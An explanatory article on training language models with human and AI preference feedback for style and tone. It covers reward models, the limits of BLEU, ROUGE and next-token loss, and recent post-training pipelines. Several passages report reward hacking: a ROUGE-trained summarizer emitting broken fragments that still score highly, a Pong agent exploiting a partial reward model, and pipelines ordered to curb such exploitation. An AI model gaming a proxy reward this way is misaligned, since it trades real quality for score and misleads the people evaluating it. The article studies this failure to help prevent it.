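# Reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback for the subjective qualities of language model text

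## What are RLHF and RLAIF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of the text it produces. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model judges the text instead. Developers use both to improve subjective qualities such as style, tone, readability and creativity, which readers have to judge because there is no correct answer to check them against. What makes a text good depends on the reader and the occasion, and nobody knows how to write that as a formula for a computer to optimise. Hugging Face's 2022 tutorial *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* begins with this difficulty.

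A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000. To write, the model draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The user's text is called the prompt, and the model's text is called the response. Because tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt can produce many different responses, and RLHF depends on this variation.

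Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers from which it computes the probabilities. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters to make the token that came next more probable. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 32 to 33 trillion tokens for each of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A pretrained model continues text fluently, but it may well continue a request with more requests instead of answering it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) repeats the next-token training on a much smaller set of example prompts, each with a response worth imitating. After SFT, the model usually answers requests.

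### Two condolence notes

Suppose a user asks for a short condolence note to a colleague whose father has died. One response reads: "Please accept my condolences on the passing of your father. I wish you and your family strength at this difficult time." Another reads: "I'm so sorry about your dad. I've been thinking of you since I heard. Please don't give work a thought this week, and if you'd like company or a cooked dinner, just say so."

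Both do what the user asked and neither contains a mistake, but the first is stiff and the second is warm. An answer key wouldn't show which is better, yet most readers could choose within seconds. Most would probably take the second, though someone who hardly knows the sender might find the offer of dinner a bit much.

Multiplying 17 by 23 is a different kind of task, because a few lines of code can check that the answer is 391. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the model must put its final answer in a fixed format so that a program can find it and compare it with the known answer. This kind of check has problems even in mathematics, because a theorem can have many valid proofs and a correct answer can be written in many equivalent forms.

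Many requests mix the two kinds. If the user wants the condolence note to be under sixty words and mention Thursday's funeral, a program can count the words and search for "Thursday", but a reader has to judge the warmth. *GLM-5* (2026), a paper on the Chinese model of that name, includes both kinds in its training goals. It separates "foundational correctness", which covers factual errors, broken instructions and clumsy language, from "emotional intelligence", which covers empathy, insight and a natural style. A third goal is task-specific quality, for work such as writing, role-play and translation. Correctness comes first, because a polished response with a factual error can mislead the user. That order seems right for the condolence note too, since naming the wrong parent would be worse than sounding stiff.

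### The loop

RLHF usually starts with a model that has already gone through SFT. In reinforcement learning terms, this model is the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible responses. The reward is a number attached to a response, and training shifts the policy toward responses with higher rewards. For 17 times 23, the reward can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The condolence note also needs a reward, and most of the RLHF process is devoted to producing one.

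1. The developer gives the policy a prompt and draws two or more responses, say the stiff note and the warm one.
2. A person reads them and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a comparison.
3. From many comparisons, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict what judges would pick. It takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Hugging Face gives about 50,000 labelled examples as the usual scale in 2022.
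4. The policy generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. A penalty keeps the policy from straying far from the reference model, the copy from which training started.

Then the developer can collect comparisons on the updated policy's responses and go round again.

Training uses a reward model instead of people's direct verdicts mainly because reinforcement learning needs a score for every response it tries, and people cannot read them all. The reward model can also score responses to prompts that no person has judged. If its scores track what readers liked about the warm note, the same training can make an apology or a thank-you letter warmer too, without anyone having to define warmth. The weakness is that the policy is trained to raise the reward model's score, which is only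 a prediction of what a reader would say.

RLAIF replaces the human judge with an AI judge, a language model that compares or scores responses, and keeps the rest of the loop the same. The developer gives the AI judge the prompt and both notes, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria, which here might include "sounds like a person who knows the recipient"), and records its choice as a comparison.

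### A backflip from 900 choices

The best-known early demonstration of the loop, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips. The paper was a joint project of the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip that came closer to a backflip. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices while the robot kept practising to earn the reward the model predicted. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

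In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, the researchers call the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify", which describes the condolence note just as well. They also tried specifying it. They wrote a reward formula by hand that paid for backward rotation, and paid more for it at greater height. That took two hours, and the robot did flip, though by their account a lot less elegantly. (The verdict on elegance was, of course, a human one.)

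The researchers judged the backflip themselves, so their other experiments are better evidence of how well people outside the project can train a system; the backflip is weak evidence of that. For most of eight standard simulated-robot tasks, hired contractors made the comparisons after reading a one- or two-sentence description, and the learning system had no access to the true reward. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning that used the true reward. Results on Atari video games were less consistent. On one game, Qbert, the system trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

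Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare two clips rather than score each one, mainly because they found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could give consistent absolute scores. They also used a simulated judge that knew the true reward to test whether comparisons teach as much as scores. On the robot tasks, fitting the reward model to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to exact scores, likely because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better. For text, Hugging Face adds that people with different values use a rating scale differently. One rater may give a seven where another gives a five, even if both would pick the warm note over the stiff one.

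The experiment also showed why developers repeat the loop. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the game of Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that once feedback stops, the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations that no person has judged, and it can set them too high. New comparisons correct those estimates and take little human effort, since people had to review only around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour.

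Researchers later applied RLHF to language models. In 2022, OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions, and released ChatGPT later that year. Hugging Face describes InstructGPT as OpenAI's first popular RLHF model.

### Where preference training sits in 2026

Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training". Its three main parts are now SFT, reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, and preference training, which here means RLHF or RLAIF. Reinforcement learning on tasks that can be verified by a program or graded with a rubric has become a standard stage, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026).

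Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, document one complete training recipe from Amazon. They trained an openly available pretrained model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, in eight stages. They began with SFT on nine million examples, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, on coding and on following instructions, then three stages of training in tool use, and finally RLHF.

They chose this order to limit reward hacking, which means raising the reward through features that do not make the response better. A reward model that scores open-ended writing is much easier to fool than a program that checks a sum, so the team limited how long training could exploit it. Although the instruction-following stage relies on an AI judge with a rubric, it runs early because the policy was already close to the desired behaviour and the judge left little room for reward hacking.

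RLHF, the last stage of this pipeline, was meant to address two problems. The earlier stages had made responses longer without making them correspondingly more useful, and none had explicitly evaluated the final response for harmful or incoherent content. After RLHF, the share of creative writing comparisons that the model won against an early version of GPT-4 rose from 38.6% to 53.0%. Its win rate on a companion set of hard general prompts rose from 83.1% to 89.1%. Scores on the mathematics and instruction-following tests that the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. RLHF therefore roughly served its purpose with little damage elsewhere, though I would not read too much into the size of the gain.

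An AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, judged the comparisons. GLM-4.5-Air, its developer's official chat model built from the same base, scored 60.3% on the same creative-writing test.

A developer who reports "RLHF" in 2026 may have hired thousands of raters or none. Chang and colleagues, for example, use the term to mean reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. They took their reward model ready-made from an open release, and no person judged any responses during the stage.

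Other developers use a similar order. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained the model first on verifiable tasks, then on software engineering, and then in a separate RLHF stage, partly to improve "overall interaction quality". *GLM-5* describes a stage that covers empathy and style after those for reasoning and tool use, followed only by a stage that recovers skills lost during earlier training.

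Not all models have this separate stage. NVIDIA trained the larger model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on chat, safety, mathematics and code in one large reinforcement learning stage. Before that, to build the chat examples for SFT, NVIDIA generated several responses to each prompt and used a reward model to select the best. Companies that keep their training recipes private disclose less detail. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the training text, but does not specify when in training the data was used or how much weight it had.

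DeepSeek has moved furthest from the 2017 loop. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* drops the separate reward model that outputs only a score. Instead, the policy itself judges responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek claims that this gives better results with only a small set of human annotations. In the condolence note example, the same network would write both versions and decide which is warmer.

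## Why do next-token prediction and metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE miss style, creativity and readability?

Collecting human judgements is slow and expensive, so researchers would skip it if an existing number already measured good writing. The two candidates that predate RLHF are the training loss, which pretraining and SFT reduce, and automatic metrics, chiefly BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases a model's text shares with a human-written text. Hugging Face considers these metrics better than the loss for measuring performance, but still limited because they compare texts by simple rules.

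### What the training loss rewards

The usual loss is cross-entropy. For each token in a training text, the training program takes the probability p that the model gave to that token after reading the tokens before it, and computes −log p. The loss is the average of these values over all n tokens:

L = −(1/n) × [log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

With natural logarithms, a token has a loss of 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power L. At a perplexity of 12, the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a guess at the roll of a fair twelve-sided die.

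Cross-entropy loss trains a model to match how often people write each thing, regardless of how well they write. A careless forum post counts as much per token as a good short story. Suppose the training data contain ten condolence notes, nine beginning "Please accept my condolences" and one beginning "I'm so sorry". The model gets the lowest average loss on the first word, 0.33, by giving "Please" a probability of 0.9 and "I'm" a probability of 0.1. If it favoured the warm opening instead, with the two probabilities swapped, the loss would be 2.08 and training would push the probabilities back.

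Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token prediction loss on different data. If a developer collects ten warm notes, the model learns to open warmly, but the preference for warmth came from the developer who picked them. SFT also never shows the model a worse note labeled as worse.

The loss also has no term for the response as a whole. If the human note has the word "dad", the loss at that point depends only on the probability the model gave to "dad". Putting the rest of the probability on "father" gives the same loss as putting it on "bicycle". *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) describes the same problem for summaries. There are many good ways to word a summary, but the loss rewards only the one in the data.

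Paulus and colleagues also discuss exposure bias. During training, the model predicts the next token of a text that a person wrote, but when it answers a user, it continues its own text, and its errors accumulate. If one token in a hundred is a bad choice, a 200-token response has an 87% chance of containing at least one, and the model then has to continue from a passage unlike those it was trained on. To reduce the problem, they fed the model its own previous token instead of the human one a quarter of the time during training, though the model still had to match the human text token by token.

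### The likeliest text is often dull

If probability measured quality, a model's most probable response would be its best. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-2 Large. They gave the model the openings of web documents and had it write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods. One method, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every step. Another, beam search, keeps several partial texts, extends each of them and retains the most probable, so it usually finds more probable text than greedy decoding does.

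Greedy decoding and beam search both produced bland text that got stuck in loops. Given an opening about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search wrote a sentence about a study in a scientific journal, then repeated the name of a Mexican university until it reached the length limit. 74% of the greedy continuations and 29% of those from beam search ended with a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.28% of the human text.

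The model gave the repetitive loops from beam search a higher probability than human text. Its perplexity was 1.48 on the beam search text and 12.38 on the human text, so beam search had not simply missed better text with a higher probability. The loops arise partly because each time a phrase appears, the model gives a higher probability to its appearing again.

Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so they keep choosing words that a reader couldn't have predicted. Text made up of only the most predictable words gives the reader very little information. This explanation would also apply to models after GPT-2, and they doubted that larger models would solve the problem while training still rewarded predicting one word at a time. GPT-2 is tiny by 2026 standards, though, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems.

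Drawing tokens at random from the model's full probabilities avoids the loops, but the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely in a given place and together come up often enough to derail the text. For the unicorn story, this method produced cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a remark about lunch. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.95. Text generated this way had a perplexity of 13.13, close to the human figure, and ended in a loop 0.36% of the time.

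Nucleus sampling makes text more coherent, but it doesn't distinguish a warm note from a stiff one. With a probability threshold of 0.95, the model from the earlier example would still open with "Please" nine times in ten. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 would exclude the warm opening entirely, because "Please" alone would meet it.

By 2023, methods that cut off unlikely tokens were widely used in text generation. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) helped explain why they work. It proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn could truly occur in that position. This guards against nonsense but not against a stiff opening, which can consist entirely of such tokens.

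Holtzman and colleagues changed only how the program picks tokens, not the model. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argued in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* that this left the underlying probabilities poor. They blamed the training objective for making repeats and common words too probable, and added a term that lowers the probability of such tokens during training. In their human evaluations, the retrained model with ordinary beam search did better than nucleus sampling, which suggests that the objective is at least partly to blame. They could write the extra term because a program can detect repeated words, but nobody has an equivalent test for stilted sentences.

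A developer also couldn't improve the writing just by aiming for less predictable text. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected human ratings of 200 short stories, half by people and half by five language models. Less predictable stories, meaning those with higher perplexity, got slightly lower ratings on almost every quality. For effectiveness, the correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relation and −1 means the two orderings are exactly opposite. Tutone and colleagues suggest that readers may find very unpredictable prose disjointed, but the correlation is too weak to be much use for picking out a good story.

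### How BLEU and ROUGE count overlap

Unlike the next-token prediction loss, BLEU and ROUGE score a whole text. They compare the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, in the model's text (the candidate) with those in one or more human-written references. Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 for machine translation, and Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 for summaries.

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n words) that also occur in the reference. It clips the counts, so each n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, "the the the the" would have a single-word precision of 1 against any reference containing "the". BLEU-4, the usual version, takes the geometric mean of the precisions for n = 1 to 4. Very short candidates could still have a high precision, so BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty.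 The penalty is 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1−r/c) if it is shorter, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the candidate.

ROUGE-N measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate contains. ROUGE-L is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the reference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives these recall formulas and a common variant that balances recall against precision.

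Take the reference "The rain stopped and the street was quiet", and three candidates:

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rain stopped and the quiet was street | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| The rain stopped and the street was loud | 0.875 | 0.86 | 0.875 | 0.84 |
| Silence settled once the downpour ended | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |

The first candidate scrambles the reference but keeps all eight of its words, so its ROUGE-1 recall is perfect. For BLEU, it matches 8 of 8 single words, 4 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 2 of 5 runs of four. The product of these fractions is 0.114, and its fourth root is 0.58. The candidate and reference are the same length, so the brevity penalty is 1 and the BLEU score is 0.58.

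The third candidate is a decent sentence with nearly the same meaning as the reference, and some readers would prefer it. It shares only the word "the" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 1/8. It shares no two-word sequence with the reference, so its bigram precision is zero, which makes its BLEU-4 score zero. The second candidate contradicts the reference but has the highest BLEU-4 score of the three.

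Researchers usually compute BLEU over a whole test set, as its designers intended, rather than on single sentences. Ideally, each sentence has several references. Modern versions also smooth the counts so that one missing match doesn't bring the score to zero. More references would raise the paraphrase's score if one of them mentioned a downpour.

But Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) showed in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that extra references also create new ways for bad text to score well. A candidate can combine pieces of different references into a sentence that nobody would write. They also found that the phrases in one 18-token machine translation could be put in at least 40,320 orders without lowering its BLEU score. Some longer sentences in the same evaluation had more than 10⁷³ possible orders. Most of these versions would make no sense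 to a reader.

### Agreement with readers

How often the scores agree with readers on real text matters more than how they handle invented sentences. Callison-Burch and colleagues examined an official 2005 evaluation of seven entries that translated Arabic into English. Human judges rated each translation for adequacy, meaning how much of the content it kept, and for fluency, which is close to readability. The entry that the judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. One of its sentences had "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", and BLEU gives no credit for this fair rendering.

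With all seven entries, BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in adequacy and 0.2% of the variation in fluency. Without the entry that people liked best, the figures rose to 87% and 74%. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among the machine's phrases and editing the result. The other six were automatic systems of the same type, and most had been tuned to raise BLEU. Seven entries are very few, as the effect of removing one shows. Still, the one entry with human editing broke the pattern, which is a bad sign for a measure of fluency. The researchers also found that BLEU greatly underrated an older kind of translation program based on hand-written rules.

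Conversation is harder to score, because good replies to the same message can vary widely. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who suggests seeing a film. The human reply in the data was "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A program's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is just as reasonable but has a BLEU score of 0.

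One study compared BLEU and ROUGE scores with people's ratings of replies from several dialogue systems. On casual Twitter conversations, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.34 for BLEU-4 and 0.12 for ROUGE-L. On technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.05, too low to distinguish from chance. Inconsistent human ratings don't explain these low correlations, because when the researchers split the judges into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95.

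Even the modest Twitter result depended partly on trivial matches. BLEU-2, which compares only single words and word pairs, had the highest correlation with human ratings of any metric on Twitter, at 0.36. When the researchers removed punctuation and very common words such as "the", the correlation fell to 0.20. Replies that were much longer or shorter than the reference also had much lower BLEU scores, although people rated them about as highly as the others.

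In newer studies, how well BLEU and ROUGE match human judgment depends on the task. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), human evaluators gave three translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen between 95 and 98 out of 100, yet the translations' BLEU scores were between 9% and 18%. In *Evaluating Spatiotemporal Consistency in Automatically Generated Sewing Instructions* (2025), sewing instructions with higher BLEU scores tended to get slightly lower human ratings. But *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, reports correlations of 0.70 for BLEU and 0.68 for ROUGE with human grades on 45 solutions. The graders didn't know who or what had written the solutions. Legal answers probably suit these metrics because a good legal answer, unlike a good condolence note, has to use particular terms in a fairly fixed order.

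A short story usually has no sensible reference to compare it with, because two good stories from the same prompt may share little beyond a few names. Tutone and colleagues therefore tested seven metrics that need no reference, including measures of varied vocabulary, repeated sentence patterns and how far the meaning changes from one sentence to the next. They compared these with human ratings of creativity and ten related qualities, such as originality, surprise and value.

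Most of the correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index, which scores how little a text derives from existing writing, had a correlation of 0.07 with rated creativity. The strongest positive correlation, between more repetitive grammar and higher ratings for elaboration, was still weak at 0.29. Varied vocabulary was at most slightly associated with lower ratings for originality. Some of the correlations may be low partly because people disagree about stories, and noisy ratings pull correlations toward zero. Still, a developer who trained a model to raise the Creativity Index would have very little reason to expect more creative stories.

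### Training on ROUGE

A weak metric does more damage as a training target than as a test, because training pushes the model toward whatever raises the score. In 2017, Paulus and colleagues trained a news summarization model on next-token prediction, then continued with reinforcement learning using ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling each token from its predicted probabilities and another by taking the most likely token at each step. Training made the sampled summary more probable if its ROUGE-L was higher than the other's, and less probable if it was lower.

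They also trained a third version on a mixture of the ROUGE reward and the next-token loss. People then rated summaries of 100 articles for readability and relevance on a scale from 1 to 10, with five raters for each summary. The raters didn't know which summary came from which model.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
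| ROUGE reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The ROUGE reward raised both ROUGE scores but made the summaries much harder to read. The usual fault was a series of broken sentences at the end. One summary of a Formula 1 article ended with fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It still scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the summary from a model trained only on next-token prediction scored 41.58. Stray words raise recall if they appear in the reference, and the reward doesn't require them to form a sentence. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, summaries ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

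This is an early case of reward hacking in text, and the reward was a fixed formula that anyone could inspect. The relevance ratings also fell, which is perhaps more surprising, since ROUGE is supposed to measure whether a text captures the important content.

Mixing the next-token loss back in repaired the damage. The mixed version scored about 0.3 points higher than ordinary training on both human ratings, though such a small lead over 100 articles is weak evidence. Paulus and colleagues reasoned that a language model captures readability better than ROUGE does, because its probabilities reflect how people normally put words together. The experiment supports this, since next-token prediction keeps sentences whole even though it doesn't distinguish a good summary from an ordinary one. In RLHF, the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model has a similar effect.

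### What the metrics and the model can do

Few critics of BLEU have called for an end to automatic metrics. Callison-Burch and colleagues still recommended BLEU for tracking gradual changes to a single system and for comparing systems of similar design, where it had agreed closely with human judgments. It takes very little computation and, unlike a panel of readers, always gives the same text the same score. They advised against using it to compare very different systems or to look for improvements in qualities that it doesn't model. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of research on automatic metrics, credits them with letting developers improve systems for particular tasks without human feedback. It also found that studies of how well these metrics agree with human judgments often contradict one another.

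Later metrics don't require identical words. BERTScore represents each token by a list of numbers that a language model computes from its context, and matches tokens with similar numbers, so "downpour" can get some credit for "rain". In the Galen study, BERTScore's correlation with human scores was 0.75, compared with 0.34 for ROUGE-L.

COMET is a language model trained further on human ratings to predict the score a person would give a translation. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) ranked 20 metrics in an annual competition, with COMET-22 second and BLEU 19th. In a separate check on 564 pairs of translation systems, COMET-22 matched the human raters' choice of the better system 84% of the time, compared with 71% for BLEU and 50% for guessing.

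The order reversed with a different group of raters. For translations into English, the organisers also had scores from crowd workers who were not professional translators and who compared each translation with a reference. Measured against those scores, BLEU picked the winner 65% of the time and COMET-22 63%. Freitag and colleagues distrust these ratings because they suspect that the workers quickly compared surface wording instead of reading for meaning. If so, BLEU did well because it also compares surface wording.

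The competition's main ranking relied on experts, mostly professional translators, who marked errors. A major error usually counted for 5 points, most minor errors for 1, and a remark that was purely a matter of opinion for 0. This scheme suits translation, where getting the meaning right matters most, but it gives style little weight, so COMET's lead is weak evidence of whether it can recognise a graceful sentence.

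COMET shows, though, that a model can learn to predict human judgements better than counting matching words does. Such a model may not need a reference translation. COMETKiwi, a related metric that compares the translation only with the original text, agreed with the human raters on 83.5% of system pairs, barely below COMET-22. A similar metric for responses to prompts would be very close to a reward model. In 2020, OpenAI researchers directly compared ROUGE with a learned reward for summaries.

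A pretrained model can write both kinds of condolence note, along with legal notices, love letters and bad jokes, because it had to learn to predict them all. Preference training can later narrow this range of styles. A user who asks for a warm note may well get one, because the request changes the probabilities. But cross-entropy doesn't train the model to choose the better note. The model from the earlier example will open about one note in ten warmly, and it assigns a higher probability to the openings of the other nine.

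## How is a judgement of taste turned into a number?

A reader comparing the two condolence notes can pick the better one, or rank them if there are five or six. She can also score each note from 1 to 10, write a critique ("the first one sounds impersonal"), or correct the draft herself. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) surveys how researchers have used each of these forms of feedback.

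Scores can hide a preference that raters share when the raters use the scale differently, although scores seem the most convenient choice because training needs a number in the end. Suppose Ana gives the warm note a 7 and the stiff one a 5, while Ben gives them a 5 and a 3. If the developer has only Ben's score for the warm note and only Ana's for the stiff one, the notes tie at 5. A comparison avoids this problem because each rater judges both notes by the same standard. Fernandes and colleagues add that scores may not separate texts of similar quality.

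Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons. Ranking four notes gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking K responses gives K(K − 1)/2. These comparisons aren't independent, though. If the rater misreads one note, the three comparisons that include it may all be wrong.

Critiques contain the most information, but they take the longest to write, and a training program can't use a sentence directly as a reward. Most developers therefore collect comparisons, even though they are less detailed.

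### From choices to scores

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. As Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Deciphered*, RLHF supposes that each rater's choices follow from a hidden reward function, and the usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a positive strength. The chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the strengths of A and B together. Writing each strength as e^r lets the score r be any number, positive or negative:

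P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) leaves only the difference between the scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 when the two scores are equal.

Nobody can observe r. The developer starts with a reward model whose scores are more or less arbitrary and adjusts it until the choices that raters actually made become as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is a product with one factor per comparison. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into something to minimise. For one comparison, the loss is:

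loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is the same −log p as in next-token prediction, with the rater's choice in place of the next token. If the reward model gives the warm note 2.0 and the stiff note 1.0, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that a rater picks the warm note is 0.731. The loss is then 0.313 if the rater picks the warm note and 1.313 if she picks the stiff one.

| Gap in favour of the warm note | Predicted chance it wins | Loss if it wins | Loss if it loses |
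|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 3.049 |

A comparison moves the scores more when the model gave the rater's choice a lower probability. The slope of the loss is 1 minus that probability, so when the scores differ by 1, the slope is 0.269 for the expected choice and 0.731 for the unexpected one. If 70 out of 100 readers pick the warm note, their 70 small pushes to widen the gap balance the other 30 larger pushes to narrow it once the predicted probability reaches 0.7. This happens at a gap of 0.85. The gap settles at a definite size because the readers disagree. If all 100 picked the warm note, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened.

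### Only the gaps have meaning

Adding 100 to both notes' scores doesn't change any prediction, because the gap between them stays the same. Raters normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the data also don't fix a common zero across prompts. If a condolence note scores 2.0 and a limerick written for another user scores 5.0, the limerick isn't necessarily the better piece of writing.

The assumption also restricts which tastes the scores can represent. If the warm note scores 1 point higher than a plain one, and the plain one scores 1 point higher than the stiff one, the model must predict that the warm note beats the stiff one 88.1% of the time, whatever readers actually prefer. No set of scores can represent a group whose majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which can happen even when each member ranks the three consistently.

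### A language model with one output

The last layer of a language model converts the model's internal summary of the text so far, a list of several thousand numbers, into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, a developer replaces this layer with one that has a single output. The new layer multiplies each number in the summary by a weight and adds up the results to produce a score. The developer uses the score from the end of the response, because the model hasn't processed the whole response until then.

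Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, built reward models this way for short stories. They started from open language models of between 1 and 8 billion parameters, added the scoring layer, and trained all the weights on 43,827 comparisons with the loss above. Training took about three hours for the smallest models and up to a day for the largest, on a machine with eight graphics processors. Starting from a language model matters because the comparisons alone could hardly teach a network both English and taste in fiction.

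A reward model of this kind is a pointwise scorer, which scores one response at a time, even though it is trained on pairs. A pairwise scorer takes both responses together and predicts the winner. *UniCreative* (2026) argues that pairwise judgement suits creative writing better because it is closer to how people judge and less affected by how hard the prompt is. It also claims that direct comparison reduces the tendency to reward wordiness. Pairwise scoring takes more computation when there are many candidates. Comparing each of 16 stories with every other takes 120 comparisons, while pointwise scoring needs only 16 scores.

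Generative reward models write their verdict as text, using the language model's ordinary output. Fein and colleagues trained one version to read two stories and answer with just "A" or "B". They trained another to write out its reasons first, by imitating explanations generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The order of the stories can affect such a model's answer, so they shuffled the stories.

Written reasons show a developer the supposed basis for a verdict, but the verdict can be right even when the reasons are bad. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that developers usually train these models by rewarding verdicts that match the rater's choice. With only two possible verdicts, a model that gives nonsensical reasons will still earn the reward about half the time, and training then reinforces those reasons.

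Li and colleagues used human critiques to correct this. Of their 60,000 training comparisons, 12,000 came with a human critique. A second model learned from these critiques to list the points that a good assessment of a given pair should cover, and to check whether the reward model's assessment covered them correctly. Assessments received extra reward for good coverage, but only if the verdict was also right. On one test set, this method reduced the share of correct verdicts that had unreliable reasons from 26% to 17%, according to an AI judge that compared the reasons with human critiques. It also raised accuracy on Fein and colleagues' story comparisons from 67.2% to 69.6%, and on a second writing test from 62.1% to 65.2%.

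### What the score leaves out

One reader may pick the warm note because it sounds like a friend, and another because it offers practical help, but the developer records the same choice for both. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) criticizes story reward models for this, since a score or a bare preference doesn't explain why one story is better. The missing reason can also affect training. A reward model fitted to such records might learn to favor offers of dinner, and give a high score to an apology that offers an angry customer dinner.

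A comparison also leaves out how strongly the reader preferred one text and whether either was good. Choosing the better of two bad texts produces the same record as choosing the better of two good ones.

An even split is particularly hard to interpret. If 50 readers out of 100 choose each note, they may see no real difference and be choosing at random. Or half may find the offer of dinner touching and half find it intrusive, and each would choose the same way every time. The best-fitting gap is 0 in both cases. If readers are indifferent, the developer can use either note, but if they disagree, the right note depends on who will receive it. Asking the same readers twice, or letting them declare a tie, would help to separate the two cases, which is impossible with only one forced choice per pair. Fernandes and colleagues make the broader point that people may give contradictory feedback on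 the same text, which a single function may be unable to capture.

### How well do the scores predict taste in writing?

The standard test of a reward model is to leave some pairs of texts out of its training and count how often it gives the higher score to the text people preferred. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

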